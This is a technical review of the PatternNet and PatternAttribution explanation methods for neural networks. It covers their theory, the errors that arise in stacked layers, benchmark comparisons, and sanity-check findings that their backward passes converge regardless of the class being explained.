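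Cov(x, y) = π₊(E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) + (1 − π₊)(E₋[xy] − E₋[x]E[y])

Here π₊ is the share of inputs for which y is positive, E₊ and E₋ are averages over inputs with positive and negative y, and E is the average over all inputs. They then require the estimated signal to match each part separately. For positive y, the estimated signal is a₊y, and solving for a₊ gives

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (w·E₊[xy] − w·E₊[x]E[y])

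The numerator is a vector with one entry per input. The denominator is a single number that makes w·a₊ equal to 1. The formula for a₋ is the same, except that the averages are over the negative cases. In the brightness example, a₊ is (1, 0) and a₋ is (0, −1), so in each case the patch that changed gets the credit.

Unlike the linear formula, the formula for a₊ is affected by a constant offset in the distractor, because it subtracts the average of y over *all* inputs while its other averages cover only the active ones. In the original two-feature example, suppose y is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and e has an average of 1 instead of 0. The linear pattern is still (1, 0), but a₊ becomes (2.5, 1.5), which gives the useless feature more than a third of the total. The offset's effects on the positive and negative parts of the covariance cancel when the parts are added, but the derivation matches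 each part separately.

Subtracting each feature's average before computing the pattern fixes the error in this example. The weakness could matter in real networks because the inputs to hidden layers usually come from other ReLUs. ReLU outputs are never negative, so their averages are positive unless the outputs are always zero.

### The two algorithms

Both methods learn the patterns once for each network and then reuse them for every image:

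1. Run the training images through the network. For each neuron, record the average of each input, and of each input times y, over the cases in which the ReLU was open. Also record the average of y over all cases.
2. Put these averages into the formula for a₊. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at many positions in the image, so all positions contribute to one pattern.
3. To explain a prediction, run the image forward and note which ReLUs are open. Choose an output neuron, such as the one for the predicted class, and start the backward pass with its value.
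4. At each layer, set the values at closed ReLUs to zero, as in an ordinary gradient computation. Then pass the rest down, but replace the weights with a₊ for PatternNet, or with w ⊙ a₊ for PatternAttribution, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.
5. Add up what each lower neuron receives from the neurons above it, and continue down to the pixels.

The backward pass never uses a₋, because nothing passes back through an inactive ReLU. Kindermans and colleagues need a₋ only to score the estimator on all inputs.

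TimeXAIgroup's *Source code for signxai.tf_signxai.methods_impl.innvestigate.tools.pattern* carries out the first two steps in a single pass over the data. The formula needs only averages, so there is no iterative training, and the code stops with an error if a user requests more than one pass. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, implements the later steps with little new code. He builds PatternNet by changing the weights used in the gradient's backward pass, then gets PatternAttribution by multiplying the stored patterns by the filters.

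PatternNet and PatternAttribution do most of their computation before the first explanation. Kindermans and colleagues report that learning the patterns for VGG-16 takes three to four hours on four GPUs, after which each explanation takes one forward and one backward pass. Alber's implementation of Integrated Gradients evaluates the gradient 32 times per image, and his version of LIME runs the network on 1,000 altered copies. The learned methods are therefore suited to explaining many predictions of one network, if its weights and suitable data are available.

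PatternNet returns the signal, while PatternAttribution returns the signal multiplied by the filter, so its scores exclude the distractor but still depend on the filter. In the first section's example, the signal lies along (1, ½) and the filter is (2, −2). PatternNet returns (y, y/2), which correctly shows that both features rise with y. PatternAttribution returns (2y, −y). When y is positive, the second feature gets a negative score because its filter weight is negative, even though a high value of this feature is evidence for a high y.

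PatternNet's values are in the same units as the pixels, so Alber rescales them to the range of pixel values and shows them as a colour image. PatternAttribution's values are contributions, which Alber shows as a heat map with different colours for positive and negative values.

Neither method can pass credit through a closed ReLU, a problem they inherit from the gradient. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (Schwarzenberg and Castle, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network whose output rises with a hidden quantity z until z reaches 1, and then stays at 1. Its two inputs contain a signal and a distractor, arranged as in the two-feature example. While z is below 1, PatternAttribution gives almost all the credit to the informative feature. Once z reaches 1, the network's ReLU closes and both features get zero credit, although the output is at its highest.

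In this test, Integrated Gradients, by contrast, gives credit on the plateau because its path from the baseline starts below the plateau, but it also wrongly credits the feature that contains only the distractor. Schwarzenberg and Castle combine the two methods by averaging PatternAttribution's backward pass along the same kind of path and multiplying the result by the distance from the baseline. The combined method gives credit to the informative feature on the plateau and almost none to the distractor.

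### Patterns as root points

PatternAttribution is also a version of deep Taylor decomposition, a framework that Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. The framework compares an input with a *root point*, a similar input for which the output is zero. In their illustration, the input is a photograph of a building and the root point is the same photograph with the building blurred. Each pixel's score is the slope of the output at the root point multiplied by the difference between the pixel's values in the two images.

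Finding a good root point for a whole network takes a slow search that may not succeed. Montavon and colleagues therefore choose a root point for each neuron separately and pass the scores down from layer to layer. A single neuron has many root points, since w·x is zero on a whole plane. One way to choose is to start at the input and move in some direction v until reaching that plane. With no constant term, the root point and the scores are

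root = x − vy/(w·v) and scores = (w ⊙ v)y/(w·v)

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) uses this general form to compare several rules. Moving along the weights, v = w, gives the w²-rule, which is the attribution from S_w. Moving along the input, v = x, leads to the root point zero and gives the z-rule. Moving along the pattern, v = a₊, gives PatternAttribution, whose scores are (w ⊙ a₊)y because w·a₊ is 1.

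For point A, with input (2.5, 2), the root point is (0, 0) under the z-rule, (2.25, 2.25) under the w²-rule, and (2, 2) with the correct pattern. The filter outputs zero at all three, but only (2, 2) is the actual distractor, which is the input with the signal removed and the disturbance unchanged.

Montavon and colleagues choose among root points according to which input values are possible. If any value is allowed, they take the nearest root point, which here is (2.25, 2.25). If inputs can't be negative, as in layers that follow a ReLU, they use only the inputs with positive weights. In the 2016 paper, Kindermans and colleagues argued that the choice should depend instead on how the data vary with the task. Moving to the nearest root point is the smallest change that brings the output to zero, but it may not resemble any variation in the data.

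The link to deep Taylor decomposition gives PatternAttribution little theoretical support. Sixt and Landgraf point out that the framework's calculation is valid only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, where the network's gradient is constant. The usual rules do not ensure this. Sixt and Landgraf tested four rules, not including PatternAttribution, on 1,000 random inputs to a small, untrained three-layer network. Every rule placed some root points outside the input's linear region.

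They also prove that if the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the whole procedure reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and its root point. If the root points move with the input, as PatternAttribution's root point x − a₊y does, the scores depend on how they move, and the theory limits this movement so little that it can justify any explanation. The argument for choosing PatternAttribution's root point therefore has to come from the covariance condition, since the Taylor framework would permit many others.

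### What happens when neurons are stacked

The covariance condition gives the right pattern for one linear neuron. No proof extends this result to a network, and Kindermans and colleagues claim theoretical soundness only for linear models. For deep networks, they claim "improved explanations". The step from one neuron to many relies on treating all neurons as independent, which their 2016 paper calls a simplifying assumption. Each neuron gets its own regression, which ignores the other neurons in its layer.

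This assumption can cause errors even in a network that computes a linear function. Suppose we build the two-feature model from two layers. One hidden neuron adds the features, x₁ + x₂, another doubles the second feature, 2x₂, and the output neuron subtracts the second result from the first. Large constants in the hidden layer keep both ReLUs active, and the output neuron cancels them. The output is x₁ − x₂, which equals y, as before.

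Apart from constants, the first hidden neuron outputs y + 2e and the second outputs 2e. The output neuron's pattern is (1, 0), so both methods correctly attribute the output entirely to the first hidden neuron. But that neuron's output consists mostly of the distractor, so its pattern describes how the features vary with y + 2e, not with y. If y and e both have variance 1, this pattern is (0.6, 0.4). Because the neuron's filter is (1, 1), PatternNet and PatternAttribution give the same result, (0.6y, 0.4y). The correct answer is (y, 0), which both methods give when a single neuron computes the same function.

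The error occurs because a hidden neuron's signal is whatever determines that neuron's output, which may include a distractor that a later layer cancels. As the distractor becomes stronger, the error grows and the scores approach (0.5y, 0.5y).

The multi-output formula from Haufe and colleagues avoids this error because it computes the patterns of all the neurons in a layer together. In this example, the joint pattern of the first hidden neuron is (1, 0) because the second neuron now accounts for the distractor. Both methods then return the correct result. For linear layers, PatternNet with joint patterns gives the same answer as a single regression of the inputs on the final output. However, joint patterns would require inverting a covariance matrix for each layer, which becomes unreliable when some neurons' outputs are nearly linear combinations of others.

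PatternAttribution divides a neuron's credit into shares that add up to 1, because w·a₊ is 1, but some shares may go to lower neurons whose ReLUs are closed for that image. The backward pass discards these shares, so the pixel scores need not add up to the output. The 2016 rule instead restricted each pattern to the active inputs and rescaled it. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that repeated backward steps in PatternNet and PatternAttribution can also lose information about the later layers.

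## Measurements on trained image, text and brain-signal networks

PatternNet and PatternAttribution have no proof for deep networks, so support for their use there has to come from experiments. Nobody knows the true reason a trained network labels a photograph as it does, so researchers use indirect tests. Kindermans and colleagues used two: the score ρ, which measures the quality of signal estimators one neuron at a time, and a test that removes parts of an image in the order a heat map ranks them.

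### Scoring the neurons of VGG-16

VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers followed by three dense layers, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the layer below. Kindermans and colleagues took a version trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and split the training images in half. They learned the patterns on the first half. On the second half, they fitted the readout v to recover a neuron's output from what remains of its input after the estimated signal is removed. They computed ρ on 50,000 validation images that neither step had used.

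The filter-based estimator S_w, which assumes that the signal lies along the weights, removed some of the information about the output in the first layer. It removed much less in higher layers, where it did little better than random directions. The two estimators that use learned patterns, the linear S_a and the two-component S_a+−, did much better throughout. They scored about the same in all but one of the convolutional layers, and S_a+− did best in the dense layers.

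Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the weights do not correspond to what the neurons detect. The low scores for S_w support this, and the design of the measurement did not force them. Subtracting the S_w estimate removes the part of the input that lies along the filter, and the remainder can predict the output only if the filter and the pattern have different directions.

But the score doesn't measure how far the filter is from the pattern. Suppose one feature is exactly y, and another is 0.1y plus independent noise a tenth as strong as the 0.1y term. The filter (1, 0) extracts y, and the pattern is (1, 0.1), about six degrees away. The second feature alone still predicts y almost perfectly, so S_w gets a ρ of only 0.005. Inputs to image networks are often redundant in this way, so a low score could mean either a large difference between filter and pattern or a small one that is easy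 to detect.

Random directions are also a very weak baseline. With thousands of inputs, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the filter, so the signal estimate must be extremely long for the filter to output y when applied to it. Subtracting this estimate from the input leaves a large component proportional to y in the residual, so the readout can easily recover y.

The high scores for the learned patterns are harder to interpret because the test is circular. Kindermans and colleagues derived the patterns by requiring zero covariance between the residual and the output, and ρ measures how much of that covariance remains. Scoring the patterns on new images guards against overfitting to the first half of the training data. It can't show that zero covariance is the right definition of the signal, because the fitting and the scoring both assume it.

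The gap between S_a and S_a+− in the dense layers is puzzling for the same reason. Kindermans and colleagues attribute it to the ReLU, which S_a ignores. But both estimators leave zero covariance on the images used to fit them, and ρ detects only linear relationships. The gap must therefore come from estimation error or from how the readouts were fitted.

### Removing patches from images

The other test examines the whole network. Kindermans and colleagues divided each image into patches of 9×9 pixels and ranked the patches by their total attribution. They replaced the top 100 patches, about 16% of the image, one at a time with each patch's average colour, and recorded the network's probability for the class it had originally chosen. They considered a heat map better if this probability fell faster.

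Random ordering did worst, followed by S_a, S_w and then S_x, which treats the whole input as signal. S_a+− produced the fastest fall by a wide margin.

A high ρ is not enough for a good heat map. In the convolutional layers, which make up most of the network, S_a had nearly as high a ρ as S_a+−, but its heat maps did worse here than even those of S_w, whose ρ was barely higher than that of random directions.

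One likely reason is that ρ pools cases where a neuron is active with cases where it is inactive, whereas the backward pass goes only through active neurons. This is how S_a could get a perfect score in the earlier brightness example despite crediting the wrong patch. Such errors may also grow as the backward pass multiplies patterns through sixteen layers, and ρ would not reflect this growth because it treats each neuron separately.

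Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt (2018) point out in *Learning Explanations from Language Data* that the score also misses any distractor left in the estimated signal.

They propose a new criterion, ρ′, which adds a term for the estimated signal:

ρ′(S) = max over v₁ of corr(w·x, v₁·S(x)) − max over v₂ of corr(w·x, v₂·(x − S(x)))

This doesn't solve the problem. For any estimator that satisfies w·S(x) = y, the filter w recovers y exactly from the estimate, however much distractor the estimate contains. The added term is then 1, so ρ′ equals ρ. Harbecke and colleagues left evaluating existing estimators with ρ′ to future research.

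The patch test has its own bias, because removal tests favour attributions to suppressors, as the algebra for linear models showed, and can also penalise a correct attribution. At point C of the two-feature example, the features are −0.5 and −1 and the output is 0.5. The correct attribution is (0.5, 0), so the test would remove the first feature first. Replacing that feature with its average of zero raises the output to 1. Multiplying each feature by its weight instead gives the attribution (−0.5, 1), so the test would remove the second feature first, which lowers the output to −0.5.

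The success of S_a+− shows that its heat maps marked patches on which VGG-16's confidence depended. It can't confirm the theory of signals and distractors, because on a linear model the theory's own answer can score worse than another method on this test.

Kindermans and colleagues replaced pixels only with the patch average, but the choice of replacement can change how attribution methods rank. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images, using ResNet-50, a later convolutional network. The ranking changed substantially depending on whether they replaced pixels with a constant, a local average, noise or something else, and it was also unstable in a vision transformer. For linear models, they proved that replacing features with zero favours the gradient times the input and Integrated Gradients, while adding uniform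 noise favours gradient saliency.

A separate comparison on VGG-16 makes the advantage of PatternAttribution look much smaller. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) contains tests of many methods, with patterns supplied by Kindermans and colleagues. Its removal score is the area between two curves, one for removing the most important tiles first and one for removing the least important first. A further test measures how many of the highest-scoring pixels lie inside a box that marks the object, on 11,849 images in which the box covers less than a third of the picture. Higher numbers are better in every column:

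| Method | Removal, 8×8 tiles | Removal, 14×14 tiles | Share inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.420 | 0.453 | 0.396 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.438 | 0.455 | 0.399 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.440 | 0.457 | 0.404 |
| Guided BackProp | 0.460 | 0.493 | 0.373 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 0.471 | 0.486 | 0.397 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.399 |
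| Per-Sample Bottleneck | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.593 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from a late convolutional layer. The paper's own method, the Per-Sample Bottleneck, adds noise inside the network and keeps only the information needed for the classification. Its developers tuned it on the removal score, which partly explains its lead on that score.

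PatternAttribution is barely ahead of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and behind Guided BackProp on removal. Guided BackProp can lead on removal even though Kindermans and colleagues attribute the losing estimator S_w to it, because it also sets negative values to zero in the backward pass, which an attribution built from S_w alone does not. So the wide margin in the original test was over other estimators in the same framework, not over the methods people were using.

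Kindermans and colleagues also compared images by eye. They found the heat maps from S_a+− the crispest and noted that PatternNet recovers a signal close to the original photograph. They rejected S_x because its estimated signal is the original photograph, which shows nothing about how the network operates. By that reasoning, the similarity between PatternNet's signal and the photograph isn't evidence that its estimator is better.

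### Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients

Schwarzenberg and Castle ran the patch test on their combination of PatternAttribution and Integrated Gradients, with 25 points on the path and a baseline of zero. They used VGG-16, all 50,000 validation images and the top 100 patches, again replaced with their average colour, and compared the new method with nine gradient-based alternatives and a random order. They report the results as curves, with this ranking from best to worst:

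1. Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients
2. PatternAttribution, Guided BackProp, Expected Gradients and two versions of SmoothGrad, all about equal
3. VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradient over noisy copies
4. Integrated Gradients and the gradient times the input, about equal
5. The plain gradient
6. Random order

PatternAttribution again only ties with Guided BackProp. Schwarzenberg and Castle consider the ranking definitive only for methods with no adjustable settings, such as these two, because different settings might have improved the other methods' results. They also acknowledge that researchers dispute the patch test.

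The combined method has a weakness that this benchmark can't detect. Schwarzenberg and Castle show that on a linear model it reduces to Integrated Gradients multiplied by the pattern. In the two-feature example, the suppressor then correctly gets zero, but the informative feature gets its full value y + e, including the distractor. That score is 2.5 at point A, where the output is only 0.5, and −0.5 at point C, where the sign is wrong. PatternAttribution gives 0.5 at both points. So although the combined method won the patch test, it no longer gives correct answers for linear models, which was the motivation for PatternAttribution.

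### Product reviews and brain signals

Harbecke and colleagues applied PatternAttribution to text. They trained a convolutional network with 150 filters, each reading two adjacent words, to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. It reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.875. They added up the attribution over the numbers that represent each word and coloured the word by its total. Word pairs with clear sentiment received strong scores, while common function words received little or none.

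The evidence is a few example reviews, with no comparison to any other method. Harbecke and colleagues observe that no highlighted word stood alone, but filters that read words in pairs would tend to produce this result whether or not the patterns were right. The examples show that the method runs on text and gives plausible output, but not that it separates signal from distractor there.

EEG is closer to the theory's origins, because the same disturbances reach several electrodes. Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition*, recorded EEG from 88 young people, 40 of them with autism, as they looked at 48 photographs of happy, sad, angry or fearful faces. For each participant, they trained a convolutional network on 47 recordings to predict the emotion shown in the remaining one, and repeated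 this until each recording had been left out once. The networks were right 93.4% of the time for participants with autism and 86.0% for the others. Participants with autism named the emotion correctly 77.6% of the time, and the others 81.5%.

The researchers compared explanation methods by removing the features ranked highest in each method's map, retraining the network and measuring the loss of accuracy. Retraining ensures that the loss isn't just a result of giving the network damaged inputs unlike those it was trained on. They compared this loss with the loss from removing features at random and from removing short slices of single channels in the order given by the same map.

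The pattern methods did not do well. At settings 0.7 and 0.9, removing the features that PatternNet ranked highest lowered accuracy more than removing slices did, but Mayor-Torres and colleagues found no significant difference from random removal. At setting 0.5, removing slices lowered accuracy more than removing the features in PatternAttribution's map did.

Neither method's maps differed significantly between participants with and without autism, but maps from a version of LRP did for sad, angry and fearful faces. We can't tell which method was right, because nobody knows whether the networks for the two groups relied on different signals. Mayor-Torres and colleagues recommend a version of SmoothGrad in their discussion because it is the easiest to implement, but in their conclusion they list LRP and the two pattern methods as the more reliable ones.

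Two features of the design limit what it can show about distractors. The recordings were whitened before training, which brings filters and patterns closer together, so the pattern methods may have had little to correct in the first layer. Suppressors also still score well in a removal test with retraining, because a model retrained without one predicts less accurately.

Simulated recordings would avoid some of these difficulties, but the main comparison that used them did not include the pattern methods. In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) tested twelve other methods and preferred DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activity on a given input with its activity on a reference input.

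### Newer architectures

All these tests of PatternNet and PatternAttribution used convolutional networks, and the image results come from a single design from 2014. There appears to be no published test of either method on a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. *Restricting the Flow* has no PatternAttribution results even for ResNet-50, because the available implementation couldn't handle connections that skip layers.

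Alber, who helped develop the pattern methods, wrote in 2019 that attention layers were still a challenge for most methods that pass scores back through a network. PatternNet learns one pattern for each fixed filter, but an attention layer computes the weights for combining its inputs from the inputs themselves, so the weights change with every input. Many transformers also use smoother activation functions than the ReLU, which leave no sharp line between active and inactive neurons for the two-component estimator to use.

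Researchers who explain transformers have generally chosen other methods. In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) used a version of LRP adapted for attention to explain LaBraM, a transformer pretrained on EEG. In a task involving real and imagined hand movements, they found that some of the trained models relied on signals from the eyes. They chose LRP partly because of comparisons made on older kinds of network, and they call a broader comparison on EEG transformers a natural next step.

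*GECOBench* (2024), a benchmark of explanations for the language model BERT, includes a "Pattern Variant" that scores each word feature by its covariance with the target. This variant doesn't use the model and gives the same scores for every sentence, so it doesn't test PatternNet or PatternAttribution.

The original conversion from filters to patterns remains in use where a network begins with linear filters. Semenkov, Kleeva and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable MEG Decoding of Perceived Speech*, built a network that matches three-second magnetic recordings of the brain to the speech the person was hearing. It picks the right clip out of 1,005 candidates 39.75% of the time. The first part of the network has 25 branches, each with a spatial filter that combines the sensors and a temporal filter that selects certain rhythms. For branch k, the estimated pattern is

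gₖ ∝ Rₖwₖ

where wₖ is the spatial filter and Rₖ is the covariance of the sensor data after the branch's temporal filter. The covariance has to come from the filtered data because the spatial filter only needs to cancel disturbances that the temporal filter lets through.

The resulting maps highlighted brain regions that earlier research had linked to speech perception, which makes the maps plausible but doesn't verify them. The formula treats each branch separately, so if a branch picks up a disturbance that a later layer cancels, the branch's map will still include it, as happened in the two-layer example. Semenkov and colleagues reduced this risk by removing two common disturbances, eye and heart activity, from the recordings before training.

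## Tests that randomise the network or shift its input

A heat map can score well on a removal test even if it depends on only part of the network. If a photograph shows a single bird, any map that outlines the bird will pick out patches that matter to the network's confidence. Even an edge detector, which uses no network, can outline the bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, checked more directly whether a map depends on what the network has learned. They replaced trained weights with random numbers and measured how much the map changed.

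### Scrambling the weights

Scrambling a layer's weights destroys what the layer learned, so a map that stays the same afterwards can't have been explaining that layer's contribution. Adebayo and colleagues scrambled networks from the top layer down, and also one layer at a time. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If maps for CT scans stay the same when the network is trained on shuffled diagnoses, they don't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

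The gradient and Grad-CAM passed these tests, while Guided BackProp failed. Integrated Gradients and the gradient times the input had mixed results. The outline of the bird stayed visible after randomisation because both methods multiply by the image, but the ranking of their signed scores almost immediately stopped correlating with the original ranking. Schwarzenberg and Castle left open how their combination of Integrated Gradients and PatternAttribution would behave in such a test.

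Adebayo and colleagues did not test PatternNet or PatternAttribution, although one of them, Been Kim, had helped to develop both. Scrambling the weights is an awkward test for PatternNet because its backward pass uses stored patterns instead of weights. A tester who scrambles the weights but keeps the old patterns can change little in the backward pass. If the tester also learns new patterns, a single neuron passes the test easily. In the two-feature example with y and e of variance 1, changing the filter from (1, −1) to (1, 1) changes the pattern from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.4). If PatternNet fails the test with new patterns, the cause must therefore be the stacking of layers.

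### Sending random vectors backwards

Sixt and colleagues tested the stack without changing the weights or the patterns. A backward pass normally starts with the value of one output neuron, but they started it with a vector of random numbers at a late layer. They repeated this with a second random vector and compared the two results at each layer below using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity between two long random vectors usually starts close to 0. If it ends close to 1, the lower layers have erased almost all the information from the layers above. Only the overall size and sign can still vary, and researchers normally rescale a map before displaying it.

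Sixt and colleagues ran their experiments on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and on a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers, trained on CIFAR-10. They used 200 validation images and five random vectors for each.

Nearly all the methods with a modified backward pass reached a similarity of at least 0.99, or an angle of at most about eight degrees. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the basic form of LRP, which amounts to the gradient times the input. PatternNet and the version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions were among the fastest to converge. PatternAttribution converged more slowly, though still exponentially.

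In convolutional layers, the measure compares the channels at each location separately, so a high value doesn't rule out differences in how strongly the map marks one region compared with another. Sixt and colleagues also compared whole maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. With positive-only LRP on VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable. When Sixt and colleagues scrambled VGG-16's last layer, one PatternAttribution map reversed its sign but otherwise looked the same.

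These findings are compatible with PatternAttribution's respectable scores in the patch tests. Sixt and colleagues point out that ImageNet photographs usually contain only one kind of object, so a map that marks the object regardless of the class will still score well.

### Why the vectors line up

A backward pass multiplies a vector by one matrix per layer. Suppose that every layer uses the same matrix, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Two vectors that start at right angles then change as follows:

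| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |
| 4 | (41, 40) | (40, 41) | 0.9997 |

Both vectors approach the direction (1, 1). The matrix triples the part of a vector along (1, 1) and leaves the part along (1, −1) unchanged, so the two vectors get closer in direction with each layer. The product of the matrices approaches a *rank-one* matrix, which sends every vector to the same line. The vector (−1, 0) becomes (−41, −40), which is the same map with its sign reversed.

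Negative entries can prevent this. If the rows are (1, −1) and (1, 1), the two starting vectors stay at right angles no matter how many layers they pass through.

Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one if the matrices converge to a limit with no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. These conditions are fairly mild, and the result covers positive-only LRP in dense layers. In simulations with VGG-16's layer sizes, products of non-negative matrices reached rank one, up to rounding error, after seven steps.

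DeepLIFT offers a check on this explanation. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

### Why patterns resemble one another

The theorem doesn't cover the pattern methods, because patterns can have negative entries. For PatternNet, Sixt and colleagues base their argument on how it learns the patterns. Up to scale, a neuron's pattern is its filter multiplied by the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. This multiplication is one step of *power iteration*, a standard procedure for finding the direction in which data vary most. Repeating the step turns almost any starting vector towards that direction. PatternNet applies only one step to each filter in the layer, but this still tends to make the patterns more alike than the filters.

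In the two-feature data, the covariance can make the patterns of very different filters almost the same. If y has variance 1 and e has variance 4, the covariance matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). Two neurons with the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) respond to different features, but their patterns, (1, 0.8) and (1, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

However, the pull depends on the filters. A neuron with the filter (1, −1) cancels the distractor, and its pattern is (1, 0) however large the variance of e. The pull also depends on treating neurons one at a time. The joint formula of Haufe and colleagues gives the first two neurons the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and these patterns are as different as the neurons' filters. The convergence may have the same cause as the error in the earlier two-layer example, where a separate regression for each neuron let a shared distractor into the pattern.

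Power iteration is therefore a reason to expect similar patterns, but only measurements can show whether trained networks have them. Sixt and colleagues computed the singular values of each layer's pattern matrix, which describe how much the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. In almost all layers of VGG-16, the largest singular value was more than six times the second largest. The matrix in the table has a ratio of only three, and it still brought two perpendicular vectors to a similarity of 0.9997 in four steps.

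A high ratio in each layer isn't enough if the layers amplify different directions. If one layer multiplies the first entry by six and the next multiplies the second entry by six, the two layers together scale both entries equally. The random-vector test shows that PatternNet's layers align well enough for the differences to disappear.

PatternAttribution multiplies each pattern by the filter, entry by entry. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that the resulting matrices must converge, but they found that these matrices have a more dominant leading direction than the plain weights. They also measured how well the leading directions of neighbouring layers match. Combining neighbouring layers made the leading direction less dominant for the plain weights, but more dominant in some layers for PatternAttribution. This analysis used a single set of learned patterns, so the results might differ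 for another network or for patterns learned from other data.

The randomisation test and the linear model favour different methods. The gradient wrongly assigns relevance to a suppressor in a linear model, but it keeps information from every layer of a deep network. PatternAttribution gives the right answer for a linear model but loses much of what the later layers contribute. Passing a randomisation test is only weak evidence for a method, since the gradient passes for any linear model simply by returning the weights. A failure is more serious if the method is meant to explain a particular prediction, because the last layers decide between the classes.

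### Replies and objections

Sixt and colleagues grant that convergence may be desirable for PatternNet, because its purpose is to recover the signal, which might lie in a single direction. But power iteration leads to the direction of greatest variation, which in the example above is close to the distractor's, (1, 1). Even when the direction of greatest variation carries a signal, a user who asks what the network detected as a cat needs a different answer from one who asks about a dog in the same picture. The argument also does little to justify convergence in PatternAttribution, which is supposed to divide up the output of one chosen neuron.

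They also accept that some applications can do without the later layers. Their example is Alzheimer's disease, where low-level features of a brain scan may be predictive enough and the image contains no competing object.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues object to using the scrambling test to rank methods. Several of them had developed LRP, and one, Klaus-Robert Müller, had also worked on the pattern methods. They tested three convolutional networks on 1,000 ImageNet images. Guided BackProp and several versions of LRP did poorly in the scrambling test, but they clearly beat the gradient, the gradient times the input and Integrated Gradients when the researchers blurred the highest-ranked regions of each image.

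Binder and colleagues give two main reasons for the discrepancy. One is that noise improves a method's score. SSIM is low when two maps are uncorrelated, so a method that produced fresh random noise each time would score extremely well. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which could explain some of their success.

The other reason is that scrambling the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour in place. The lower layers still respond strongly to some regions and hardly at all to others, and random weights above them tend to preserve the difference. Suppose a neuron receives two groups with the same number of activations, and every value in one group is at least ten times every value in the other. Binder and colleagues prove that if the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of matching it under random weights. Skip connections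 preserve even more. When they scrambled one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original scores, so an accurate map should have stayed similar too.

They conclude that the test can show whether scrambling affects a map, but can't rank the methods that pass. They did not test PatternNet or PatternAttribution, and they did not address the rank-one argument. Their objections apply to SSIM scores for pattern methods after scrambling, since some similarity is legitimate. The objections apply much less to the random-vector test, which leaves the network intact. Noise could make the gradient's vectors look more different than they should, but it can't explain why PatternNet's become nearly identical. A good score in the blurring test also doesn't rule out that a map ignores the class, if the photographs contain one main object.

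The test result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) combined several objects in one image, so that the task determined which object was relevant. Guided BackProp and the plain gradient both passed. In a single-object image, a trained network and a random one may respond to the same pixels, so similar maps are weaker evidence against the method. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless found that the methods that leave the gradient unmodified were all sensitive to scrambling in its image tests, which fits the account of Sixt and colleagues.

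Arras and others suggested in 2022 that convergence might be a problem only in very deep networks. They had found that positive-only LRP marked the right objects in CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with questions about them. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network, which answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, and compared 1,000 maps. The maps moved to other objects when the question changed, but looked the same when they were computed for a wrong answer. The network combines the question with the image features before its later layers, so the question can affect the map even if those layers can't. A map can therefore mark the object the question is about and still contain no information about why the network chose its answer.

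### The freedom to choose root points

Deep Taylor decomposition, the framework behind PatternAttribution, does not prevent this problem. Montavon and colleagues describe the root point as the one free variable in a Taylor decomposition. Sixt and Landgraf note that positive-only LRP, which provably converges in dense layers, follows from a choice of root points recommended in the framework.

A single neuron illustrates this freedom. At point A of the two-feature example, the input is (2.5, 2), the filter is (1, −1) and the output is 0.5. To give 90% of the credit to the useless second feature, we can choose the root point (2.45, 2.45), where the filter outputs zero. The scores are then (0.05, 0.45), which add up to the output as required. We can get any other split by choosing a different root point.

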